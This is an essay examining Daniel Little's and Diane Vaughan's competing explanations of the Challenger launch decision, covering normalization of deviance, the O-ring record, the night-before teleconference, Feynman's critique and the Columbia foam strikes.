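# Daniel Little on Diane Vaughan, Normalization of Deviance, and the Challenger and Columbia Disasters

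## Daniel Little, Diane Vaughan and the idea of normalization of deviance

Daniel Little is a philosopher of social science at the University of Michigan who writes about the organizational causes of technological disasters. He earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1977 and was chancellor of the university's Dearborn campus from 2000 to 2018, according to his University of Michigan staff profile, *Daniel E Little*. His books cover topics including peasant China, Marx, the philosophy of history and the nature of government. He has developed his views on accidents on Understanding Society, an academic blog that began in November 2007, according to his CV (Little, 2020). Little calls the blog "open-source philosophy" and an experiment in thinking, and he sometimes returns to a case years later and sees it differently.

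In *Philosophy and the study of technology failure* (Understanding Society, 2018), Little asked what he, as a philosopher, could add to the study of accidents that engineers, organizational specialists and policy experts would not do better. He was unlikely to do original empirical research, he conceded. But philosophers of biology have improved biology without running laboratories, by examining how its theories explain things and what evidence confirms them, and he thought someone could do the same for accident studies. Accidents also raise questions of fault, which philosophers have long discussed. He expected his main finding to be that a "systemic organizational defect of some sort" lies behind many accidents and often goes unrecognized.

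He had held much the same view ten years earlier. In Understanding Society's *Explaining technology failure* (2008) he called technology failure "often or usually a social outcome" and asked for a "sociology of safety". He used the space shuttle Challenger as an example and drew on the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan. He has kept returning to both. In Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) he called Vaughan's book on Challenger excellent but rejected its conclusion about the launch decision. In Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* (2023) he listed the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, among a few cases that executives in risky industries ought to read.

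Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its solid rocket boosters. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, also with seven people aboard, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its left wing during launch.

### Vaughan's book

Vaughan taught at Boston College when she published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. In December 1985 she had agreed to think about a conference paper on secrecy in organizations, and she was still looking for a topic when Challenger exploded a month later, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Newswise reports that the book took about nine years of research.

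Vaughan's method is clearest in her account of how she abandoned her first hypothesis. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she wanted a case of organizational misconduct to compare with corporate crime and police misconduct. NASA seemed ideal because the presidential commission's summary volume described schedule pressure, rule violations and managers who kept bad news from their superiors. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own procedures and found that NASA had complied in all three cases. She dropped the misconduct hypothesis and began to reconstruct, in order, every important decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, asking what each one had meant to the people who made it.

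She calls this historical ethnography, the recovery of a culture from the documents its members left behind. She had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to draw on at the National Archives, along with some 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of those interviewees never testified in public. She also conducted her own interviews, but waited to question the five key NASA managers until 1992, when she knew the record well enough to ask them something new. By then they had had six years to settle on a version of events, which is a reason for caution. To guard against this, she compared what people told her and the investigators with what they had written at the time.

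Vaughan concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". She attributed it to the normalization of deviance, the process by which an organization comes, one decision at a time, to treat a departure from expected performance as acceptable. She rejected the view that NASA managers were amoral calculators who knowingly broke safety rules because they expected to gain more than they would lose.

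### The O-ring record

The theory depends on the engineering history, and the fullest public account of it is the June 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman. Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, built each booster from steel cases stacked end to end. At each joint, the rim of one case slotted into a groove on the next, and two O-rings ran around the joint to close the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, pressure was supposed to force the primary ring into the gap and seal it, and the secondary ring was a backup. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch either ring.

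In 1977, before the shuttle had flown, Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The two halves of the joint bent away from each other when the joint should have tightened, an effect that engineers called joint rotation, and the gap at the primary ring opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol doubted that this mattered much, but Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, thought it did. In a report of 21 October that year, he listed the options, called "no change" unacceptable, and recommended redesigning the joint as the best long-term fix.

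Vaughan accuses the Commission of misreporting Ray as having called the design itself unacceptable. She is partly right, since the Commission quotes him correctly in its detailed text but refers at the start of the same chapter to engineers who judged the design unacceptable. The two readings differ little in any case. In January 1979 Ray drafted a memo, which his branch chief signed, calling Thiokol's defence of the joint "completely unacceptable". By 1980 NASA had adopted larger O-rings and thicker shims, but management never recommended a redesign of the joint before the accident.

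O-ring erosion first occurred in flight on the second shuttle mission, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. This was the deepest erosion anyone would find on a primary O-ring in the joints between booster segments. No one raised it at the top-level review for the next flight.

NASA then formally dropped the assumption that the secondary ring would seal the joint if the primary ring failed. Since November 1980 the joint had been classified as "Criticality 1R", with the R standing for redundancy. Tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure, joint rotation could leave the secondary ring unable to seal. On 17 December 1982 they changed the classification to Criticality 1, which meant that failure of the primary ring could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. The shuttle programme's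 rules required backup systems, so NASA headquarters approved a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still considered the joint redundant in nearly all circumstances, and some documents at Thiokol and Marshall carried the old classification long after the change.

### How the cycle worked

Vaughan found that decisions about the O-rings repeatedly followed the same five steps. A flight or test produced a signal of possible danger. Officials acknowledged it in the formal record, and engineers reviewed the evidence. The organization then formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew.

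After mission 41-B flew in February 1984, inspectors found erosion on the primary O-rings in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall entered the damage in its tracking system. During the review, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and laboratory tests showed that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal. That left a margin of about five percent. One Marshall engineer called Thiokol's plan to resolve the problem "very weak", and another warned that failure of the putty could burn both rings and lead to catastrophe. At the top-level review on 30 March 1984, NASA nonetheless approved the next mission, 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The shuttle flew a week later and returned safely.

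After that, reviewers used 0.090, originally an estimate of how bad an unexplained fault might get, as the standard for judging the next case of damage. They treated anything below it as within experience. In Vaughan's account, the decisive step was that the first acceptance set a quantitative standard and a successful flight turned it into a precedent.

NASA soon relied on this precedent. Mission 51-C flew on 24 January 1985 (Little's 2019 post gives the 25th) with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch yet. Engineers found blow-by at two of the joints between segments, where hot gas had passed the primary ring before it sealed and left soot behind it. At one of them the heat had reached the secondary ring, which had never happened before. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, said the grease between the rings was black as coal. Thiokol told Marshall that the condition was "not desirable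 but is acceptable". When the matter reached NASA headquarters on 21 February, a single chart citing the 41-C review listed it as an acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy, although NASA had formally withdrawn that redundancy more than two years earlier.

Mission 51-B flew on 29 April 1985, and on 25 June Thiokol took apart one of the joints where the nozzle met the booster. Gas had eroded the primary ring by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090, and the ring had never sealed. The gas had also eroded the secondary ring, but that one held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches. His team concluded that the limit applied only to rings that sealed, that the leak test on this joint had used too little pressure to expose a bad one, and that a stronger test would catch the fault in future.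 Sally Ride, the astronaut on the Commission, objected to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the other joints was suspect as well. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

Both organizations knew that the stronger leak test blew holes in the putty, which let jets of gas reach the O-rings. The Rogers Commission found one damaged O-ring in the joints between segments over the first nine flights. After the test pressure in those joints went up to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of missions had such damage.

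Vaughan argues that nobody at the time saw these events together, as we do in hindsight, when they seem to lead plainly to disaster. In *System Effects*, she sorts the warnings into mixed, weak and routine signals, and the Commission's table of flights supports her fairly well. The warnings were mixed in late 1984, when two undamaged flights followed a damaged one. The damage on 51-C was a weak signal because Thiokol attributed it to the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which seemed unlikely to recur. Damage was certainly routine in 1985, when eight of the year's nine flights came back with some erosion, blow-by or heating of an O-ring.

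### What kept it going

Vaughan found that engineers and managers mostly agreed before 1986, though she had expected conflict because engineers were supposed to answer for safety and managers for cost and schedule. The engineers who would oppose the Challenger launch had prepared many of the charts that described erosion as acceptable. She attributes this agreement to what she calls the culture of production, the shared assumptions that make schedule, cost and rule-following part of ordinary good engineering work. NASA's managers were engineers by training, and their profession had taught them to expect tight budgets, respect hierarchy and settle for a design that was good enough. These habits suited the conditions that the White House and Congress created when they cut the shuttle's funding at the start of the programme and made efficiency the measure of success.

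Within this culture NASA stopped flying for some faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it would not halt the programme for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. One booster manager told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a booster whose parachutes failed sank and cost money, whereas eroding O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". It matters to Vaughan that the manager never had to weigh lives against dollars, and that the ranking of problems had come to him as a normal part of the job. A critic could quote the same remark as proof that money came before safety.

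Vaughan says the people who were supposed to check the engineers' judgment were hampered by structural secrecy, in which division of labour, hierarchy and paperwork keep people from seeing the whole risk, even though no one intends to hide it. NASA's main check was the Flight Readiness Review, which passed each risk assessment up from the contractor through Marshall and the Johnson Space Center to headquarters. Engineers at the lowest level could argue for a day over thick packages of charts, but at the top the same material took up two pages and ten minutes. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for their budget, and outside inspectors came rarely and looked at whatever the engineers had marked as serious.

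The Rogers Commission documented this shrinkage without using Vaughan's term. The February 1985 briefing on cold and blow-by was 18 pages long at the intermediate level, but headquarters saw only one page, which didn't mention temperature. Senior officials apparently never learned of the July 1985 launch constraint. That December, Thiokol's Brian Russell asked for the erosion problem to be closed in the tracking system while his colleagues were still trying to solve it. When the chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew, so the constraint did not come up as an open item at the final review. Mulloy testified that the entry was an error.

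Structural secrecy does not explain everything, however. Vaughan maintains that everyone knew about the recurring damage and differed only over its meaning, yet John Young, the chief astronaut, wrote after the accident of a "secret seal" that nobody he knew had known about. And on 19 August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed briefing covering every earlier case of erosion. The Commission judged that this was enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Vaughan can reply that the presenters recommended faster work on the seals but declared in the same document that it was safe to keep flying. That helps explain why headquarters accepted that conclusion, but it is harder to say that the structure had hidden the problem from them.

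### Deviance without rule-breaking

In Vaughan's account, the O-rings deviated from what the design predicted, and the decisions to fly with them looked deviant to outsiders after the accident. The people who made those decisions saw them as correct procedure, so "deviance" here does not mean that engineers broke rules and got used to it. Feynman had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found them on the charts for other shuttle parts too, and traced them to a 1981 NASA document that required engineers to decide before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable. A waiver was likewise a signed exception that followed an extra review, not evidence that someone had ignored a rule.

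Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules fits the evidence on the waivers less well than she allows. It holds better for how they assessed the risk than for how they reported it. Marshall's own rule let a flight go ahead if there was sufficient reason to think the problem would not recur on it. But NASA also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall failed to do so. The Commission found no mention of this constraint or its waivers in any review briefing.

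Vaughan makes a similar argument about language. When Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a memo of 31 July 1985, she says, his readers took it as a bureaucratic label, one that NASA attached to more than 700 shuttle parts. They may well have, but Boisjoly also wrote that the survival of a joint could be a "jump ball", and of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and neither phrase is bureaucratic. His colleague Bob Ebeling had come to believe by December 1985 that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, though he admitted to the Commission that he had not told the right people. So the engineers were more uneasy than the formal record of agreement suggests, and Vaughan probably understates their unease because she relies on that record. "You make us sound like puppets," Boisjoly objected when she sent him her draft.

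### Feynman and the argument from survival

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Rogers Commission, had already given a harsher reading of the same history in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. He began by noting that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean expecting one loss in 300 years of daily flights. He attributed the managers' confidence partly to the faulty inference that eroded seals were safe because a shuttle had flown with them and returned. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger is no reassurance about the next.

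Feynman also criticized the engineering analysis that was meant to support the inference. Officials had noted that erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load the bridge was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design called for no crack at all. The model that predicted maximum erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data on a similar material, with some points at twice the predicted value. Nobody understood why some joints eroded and others did not, so nobody could rule out much worse erosion on the next flight.

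Vaughan answers that no one was playing Russian roulette, since engineers analysed the damage every time before they agreed to fly. She is right that they relied on calculations and tests, but this does not adequately answer Feynman. He knew about the calculations and thought them poor. Vaughan herself also says that the success of later missions helped to convince the engineers, which is the inference Feynman was attacking.

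Feynman and Vaughan mostly answer different questions. Feynman asks whether a safe return is good evidence that the next flight will be safe, and shows that it is not unless someone understands the cause of the damage. Vaughan asks how so many trained people came to accept that evidence, and why nobody stopped them despite NASA's many reviews. Feynman's criticism could be entirely correct without explaining this. He did look beyond the boosters, at the main engines, and found that standards had slackened there too. Under the original rule, engineers certified a part for half the time that two samples had run without failure, and a crack counted as a failure. By 1986 the limit for one set of turbine blades was 1,375 seconds at full power, a running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. Vaughan took the spread of "acceptable risk" across the shuttle as a sign that the booster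 engineers were behaving normally for NASA. Feynman would not have disputed this, but he thought it made the problem worse.

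## The Challenger launch decision: production pressure or accepted deviance

On the night before Challenger flew, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, and the company's executives overruled them. Little and Vaughan disagree most sharply about those few hours. Little explained in Understanding Society in 2019 that Allan McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), had changed his view of the launch. McDonald directed Thiokol's solid rocket motor project and represented the company at the launch site. Little was most surprised to learn from the memoir how fully and precisely the engineers had understood the danger.

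### The teleconference of 27 January

Forecasters expected 22 to 26°F at Cape Canaveral by morning, roughly 30 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. That afternoon Bob Ebeling called McDonald in Florida to say the engineers in Utah were worried about the O-rings, and McDonald arranged a teleconference. McDonald later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

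The O-rings had to seal in the first fraction of a second after ignition, before the joint opened too far. Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would slow them down. The rubber would shrink, so the joint would squeeze it less. It would also harden, and the grease around it would thicken. He compared the effect to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. For the first 170 milliseconds the secondary ring could still stop a leak, but he thought it quickly became less likely to after that. He feared that a cold primary ring would seal so late that hot gas would get past both.

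Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, closed the presentation by recommending against a launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the January 1985 flight. Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review by the safety consultancy Aerossurance.

The managers from the Marshall center objected. Lawrence Mulloy called the data inconclusive and, in McDonald's account, shouted, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, had understood that the motors were good from 40 to 90°F.

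Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme and had so far backed the engineers, asked for five minutes off the line, but the caucus lasted about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, and each gave up when he saw that he was not persuading anyone. Mason then told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund and the other executives agreed to launch, and Kilminster read their reasons to NASA. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald, by his own account, refused to sign the written recommendation, so Kilminster signed it and faxed it to NASA.

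### Little's argument

Little starts from what the engineers knew. They had worked on the problem for at least a year, they could explain how the seal might fail, and they had soot from an earlier flight as proof that hot gas had already passed a primary ring. He adds that they do not seem to have disagreed among themselves. According to McDonald's reconstruction of the caucus, the executives gave no technical reply when Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their concerns.

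Thiokol's executives had a commercial reason to please NASA, their largest customer. NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed signing a large fixed-price contract for the next batch of motors. Little, citing McDonald, reports that the two together could cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. NASA had its own reasons to launch, since it wanted to reach 24 flights a year and delays threatened its prestige, hopes of commercial revenue and funding from Congress.

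Little infers that executives at NASA and Thiokol gave way to business pressure despite well-supported doubts about safety. He argues that this is not just hindsight, because the engineers had specific reasons to stop the launch before it happened. He concludes that both organizations could and should have prevented the disaster, and he blames their senior executives for putting production pressure and business interests ahead of safety.

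Little's argument is weak where it moves from motive to decision. A billion-dollar contract gave the executives a reason to agree with NASA, but that doesn't show they agreed for that reason, and Little reports no remark about the contract from anyone in the caucus. He claims about as much as the evidence allows when he writes that management "appears to have been under great pressure" and that his conclusion is "hard to avoid".

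### Vaughan's case

Little acknowledges that Vaughan's assessment is "directly at odds" with his, and quotes her at length. She points to NASA's fiercest critics, McDonald, Boisjoly, Feynman, the astronaut John Young and the NASA analyst Richard Cook, who all spoke freely to the press. She writes that none of them accused a NASA manager of knowingly breaking safety rules, or of risking lives that night to keep to the schedule.

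This deserves some weight, because these people had every reason to make the accusation if they believed it. But a critic may suspect a motive without having the evidence to allege it, and Vaughan was writing more than a decade before McDonald's memoir appeared. She also goes too far in adding that nobody had even alleged that individuals put economic interests above safety in the launch decision. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer", which is close to what Little says about Thiokol. Vaughan's point is therefore a stronger defense of NASA's managers than of Thiokol's.

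Vaughan argues more fully against the amoral-calculator explanation in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), published two years after her book. She objects that scholars and regulators often assume this model and seldom test it. She cites a study of 17 cases of misconduct in public organizations, which found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. She accepts that amoral calculation happens, but argues that it did not happen in the Challenger case.

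Vaughan says that production pressure "played a critical role in the fatal decision", but in her view it worked "at a prerational level", by shaping what engineers and managers regarded as a sensible option before they began weighing their options. Little thinks that managers saw the choice between safety and business and chose business, whereas Vaughan thinks that the culture of production had settled much of the matter before they chose.

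Her best evidence is how the engineers prepared their case against launching. They knew that expensive launch preparations would begin at midnight, so they set themselves a deadline that would let NASA decide before then. To meet it, they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers then found errors that contradicted the engineers' own argument. A shared habit of respecting the schedule can explain this haste, but greed cannot, because nobody in Utah who wanted to stop the launch had a selfish reason to weaken the case against it.

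Vaughan also explains why the objections faded after the caucus. The 34 participants sat at three sites with no video link. Because Thiokol had muted its line, nobody in Florida or Alabama knew that its engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites expected NASA to call off the launch. Some participants with useful information kept quiet out of deference to rank or to the specialists. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the rings but no catastrophe, and the one who feared a catastrophe had not spoken during the call.

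Vaughan's account explains the caucus less well. The executives had a written recommendation against launching from their own engineers, two of whom were still defending that recommendation in the room. Culture may have made approving the launch look more reasonable, but the four executives still had to choose.

### The temperature evidence

Much of the argument that night was about a single warm flight. When Boisjoly said that cold had made the blow-by worse, someone answered that mission 61-A had also suffered blow-by, at 75°F, in October 1985. Boisjoly had inspected the hardware from both 61-A and the cold flight, 51-C. On 51-C, the blackened grease ran along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the two joints; on 61-A there was less of it and it was not as dark. But when others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get more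 data on how well cold O-rings spring back.

The managers had compared only the flights with damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F. Those temperatures look unusual only when the flights without damage are included, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident did afterwards. The Commission counted only damage at the joints between booster segments, not the more frequent damage at the nozzle joints.

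| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 20 |

If temperature made no difference and the seven flights with damage fell at random among the 24, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would show damage would be about 0.3 percent. There are 10,626 ways to choose four flights from 24, and in only 35 of them do all four flights have damage.

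This somewhat overstates the evidence. The Commission chose 65°F as its dividing line after seeing the results, and temperature was not the only thing that varied between flights. Only one of the first nine flights had damage of this kind, so at least three of the four cold flights came later, when NASA was also using the stronger leak test that blew holes in the putty. The calculation also covers only the odds of damage. The table cannot give the odds that a joint would fail completely, because all 24 flights had returned safely and none had launched at a temperature close to the one forecast for Challenger.

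However, it does answer the objection about 61-A. One warm flight with blow-by is compatible with a strong effect of cold, and NASA and Thiokol had the flight history they needed to see this. The Commission found that neither had done the analysis. Vaughan says two of the Commission's investigators, neither an engineer, did it after the accident, and she believes their chart would have stopped the launch if the engineers had produced it. Aerossurance reports a similar judgment by the statistician Edward Tufte, but questions how much of the data anyone had collected in one place by January 1986.

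The evidence is stronger for Little's claim that the disaster was avoidable than for his claim about what the engineers knew. Their physical account of the danger was sound, but they had not assembled the best statistical evidence for it. The table also doesn't show what the managers believed that night, because nobody had made the comparison and so they could not have knowingly disregarded it. One can still blame both organizations for not making it in the year after 51-C, but the charge would then be negligence rather than calculation.

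### What the executives believed

McDonald is an imperfect witness to the caucus. He was in Florida while it took place in Utah, he relied on the memories of those present, and his book came out 23 years later. But the main facts do not depend on his account. Boisjoly described the caucus, including the remark about the hats, to the Rogers Commission within weeks of the accident, and Lund did not dispute the remark when the chairman asked him about it.

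The same testimony complicates McDonald's story in places. Mulloy and Hardy both recalled that just before the caucus McDonald asked Kilminster to consider that the secondary ring was in a position to seal, which Hardy took as support for launching. Mulloy said he didn't know of anyone asking McDonald to sign the recommendation, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents. He also thought people had taken the "next April" remark out of context. He said NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and a new 53°F minimum might ground the shuttle until spring.

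Mason's testimony is harder for Little to explain. Mason said the caucus did discuss the engineering, and accepted that a slower primary ring might allow some blow-by and erosion. But someone pointed out that a ring with 0.125 inch cut out of it had still sealed in tests. The executives concluded that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Neither reason was good. The first used the reasoning about safety margins that Feynman would later attack, and the second relied on a backup that NASA had formally stopped counting on in 1982. But the executives may have believed both reasons, and both organizations had accepted the same ones for earlier flights.

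The engineers were also less united than Little suggests. Boisjoly insisted that nobody in the room spoke in favour of launching, but he also said that only he and Thompson kept opposing it vigorously, and that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision.

McDonald's best argument was that NASA had supposedly qualified the motor only down to 40°F, a point that did not depend on the disputed link between cold and damage. He told Mulloy during the caucus that this mattered even if NASA rejected the 53°F limit. Mulloy replied that the 40 degrees referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours at 100 below zero. He testified that he could see why NASA questioned the 53°F figure, but not how it could accept a recommendation to fly below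 40°F. Mulloy's reply did not show that the seals would work in such cold. Mulloy did have two laboratory tests in which an O-ring had performed at 30°F, but he conceded to Sally Ride that they had not used an actual joint.

Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had moved. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Boisjoly also remembered this reversal and blamed NASA's comments for it, but Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier flights. Lund's account gives some support to both Little and Vaughan. If NASA's managers pushed harder than usual, as even Vaughan says they did, production pressure is a plausible reason. But the burden could shift to the engineers so easily because years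 of reviews had already classed damaged O-rings as an acceptable risk.

The commercial motive also makes little sense without that history. An executive who expected to lose a shuttle would hardly launch it to save a billion-dollar contract. If the contract influenced Mason and his colleagues, they must also have thought that a disaster was unlikely, and the earlier flights had encouraged them to think so. Most likely, business pressure made them want to believe the reassuring analysis, and accepted deviance gave them grounds to believe it. On this reading, they were perhaps reckless, but not amoral calculators in Vaughan's sense. This is compatible with Little's verdict, because people can put business ahead of safety without expecting anyone to die.

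### Cause and blame

Little moves quickly from how the decision came about to who deserves blame for it. Vaughan separates these questions more than her phrase "mistake, not misconduct" suggests. In the 1998 article she writes that "people must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm", but she argues that punishing individuals does not go far enough, since their replacements will face the same pressures. She also considers the role of more senior figures, the NASA leaders, members of Congress and administration officials who had made routine, economical spaceflight a priority, though she does not accuse them of intending harm either.

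Allinson (1998) disputes this in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book for Business Ethics Quarterly. He argues that the word "mistake" makes the decision sound trivial and hides who was accountable for it. He points out that Vaughan herself reports that top officials purposely weakened NASA's internal safety system, and he doubts that anyone can call that routine. He also thinks it unconscionable that nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. He concludes that the disaster "could and should have been prevented", and Little reached a similar conclusion 21 years later.

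Allinson is most persuasive about rules. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that he had himself decided not to take the matter to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Late that night he and Mulloy did telephone Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters and about ice on the launch pad, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy defended the omission by saying that his level had resolved the issue and no launch rule had been broken. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, replied that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that he would not have launched if he had known.

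Vaughan maintains that the managers followed NASA's reporting rules. Allinson replies that this is no excuse in an emergency, and that they should have broken the rules if necessary. But they may not have complied. Aldrich testified that the programme required managers to pass critical problems up to him, and supposed that Marshall's people had not thought this one serious enough. If so, they complied only if their judgment of the problem's seriousness is accepted, and that judgment is in dispute. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, suggests that the rules themselves were unsatisfactory, a possibility he thinks Vaughan overlooks. An incident on the launch pad supports his view. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, the one that would fail, but did not report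 it because NASA had no launch rule about surface temperature.

The managers' sincerity does not settle the matter either. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's own history of the Marshall center, accuses the Commission of dismissing what Marshall's engineers and managers said. It argues that because they had studied the joints carefully and believed them safe, they "did not predict the accident and could not have prevented it". The first claim may well be true, but the second does not follow. Hardy had said that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol's executives in Utah could have stopped the flight by backing their engineers, whatever anyone at Marshall believed.

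Jones, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, thinks that neither Vaughan nor the Commission identifies the fundamental cause. During Apollo, NASA stopped calculating the overall odds of an accident because the results were so alarming. Without that check, it then approved a shuttle with fragile heat-shield tiles, a crew cabin beside the rockets and no means of escape. At a risk of roughly one loss in 100 flights, NASA was likely to lose a shuttle sooner or later. Jones's account explains why the programme was so dangerous, but not why NASA launched Challenger after the contractor's engineers had advised it to wait.

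## Columbia: foam strikes and the investigation board's findings on culture

Vaughan based her theory on one accident, Challenger, after which NASA reorganized its safety system. Columbia is therefore a test of whether deviance could also be normalized with a different part, and whether the process could survive reforms meant to end it. Most of the evidence comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which reprints many of the e-mails, log entries and meeting transcripts the Board relied on.

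### How foam became a maintenance matter

The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen, and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on it. The orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, had heat-shielding tiles so soft that a thumbnail could mark them, so NASA's specification allowed no debris to come off the tank's critical zone. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. NASA had photographs from 79 missions, and they show foam coming off on 65.

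Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where the front of the orbiter joined the tank. NASA first saw a loss there in June 1983 and recorded it as an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that the problem had to be solved before the next launch or shown not to threaten the vehicle or crew. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the review papers contained nothing about correcting the foam. In 1990 reviewers began to call foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In June 1992 a piece of about 26 by 10 inches came off and caused the largest area of tile damage yet. Two offices closed that case with contradictory labels, one as an "accepted flight risk" and the other as "not considered a flight or safety issue".

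On 7 October 2002 a corner of the foam ramp broke off during a launch of Atlantis and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly. A board chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, declined, the first time it had done so for a known loss from the ramp. It asked the tank's managers to find the cause, but let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. At the review for the first of them, the tank's project manager argued that foam had never done dangerous damage in 112 flights and, incorrectly, that nobody had changed the ramp's design. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp foam would stay on.

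The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called that figure a sleight of hand. The safety office had counted 61 flights, leaving out three known earlier losses, and had treated the right ramp, which had never lost foam, as equivalent to the left. The Board found seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10 percent, including the loss on Columbia's last flight. NASA had overlooked two of the seven, so it would be unfair to hold the full 10 percent against the reviewers. But they could have known about four losses in the 71 such flights before Columbia's last, a rate of nearly 6 percent. At that rate, the chance of losing ramp foam at least once in the next two flights was about 11 percent, compared with 2 percent using the safety office's figure. NASA had no analysis that connected these odds of losing foam to the odds of losing a shuttle.

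The history of foam strikes closely resembles Vaughan's account of the O-rings, including the use of safe returns as evidence of safety. It fits her claim about rule-following less well. She found that NASA followed its own procedures in accepting O-ring damage, but in October 2002 managers abandoned the established practice of treating a ramp loss as an anomaly.

### The deadline for Node 2

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board suspected that pressure to meet a launch date had influenced this decision. NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared it would lose support in the White House and Congress if it missed the date. The date had seemed realistic in 2001, but by late summer 2002 delays had used up most of the slack, and NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters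 sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch.

Classifying the foam problem as an anomaly would have required NASA to deal with it before the November flight. If that flight had slipped beyond early December, a space station crew would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit and Node 2 would have been late. Columbia was not going to the station, but managers planned to modify it for station work as soon as it landed.

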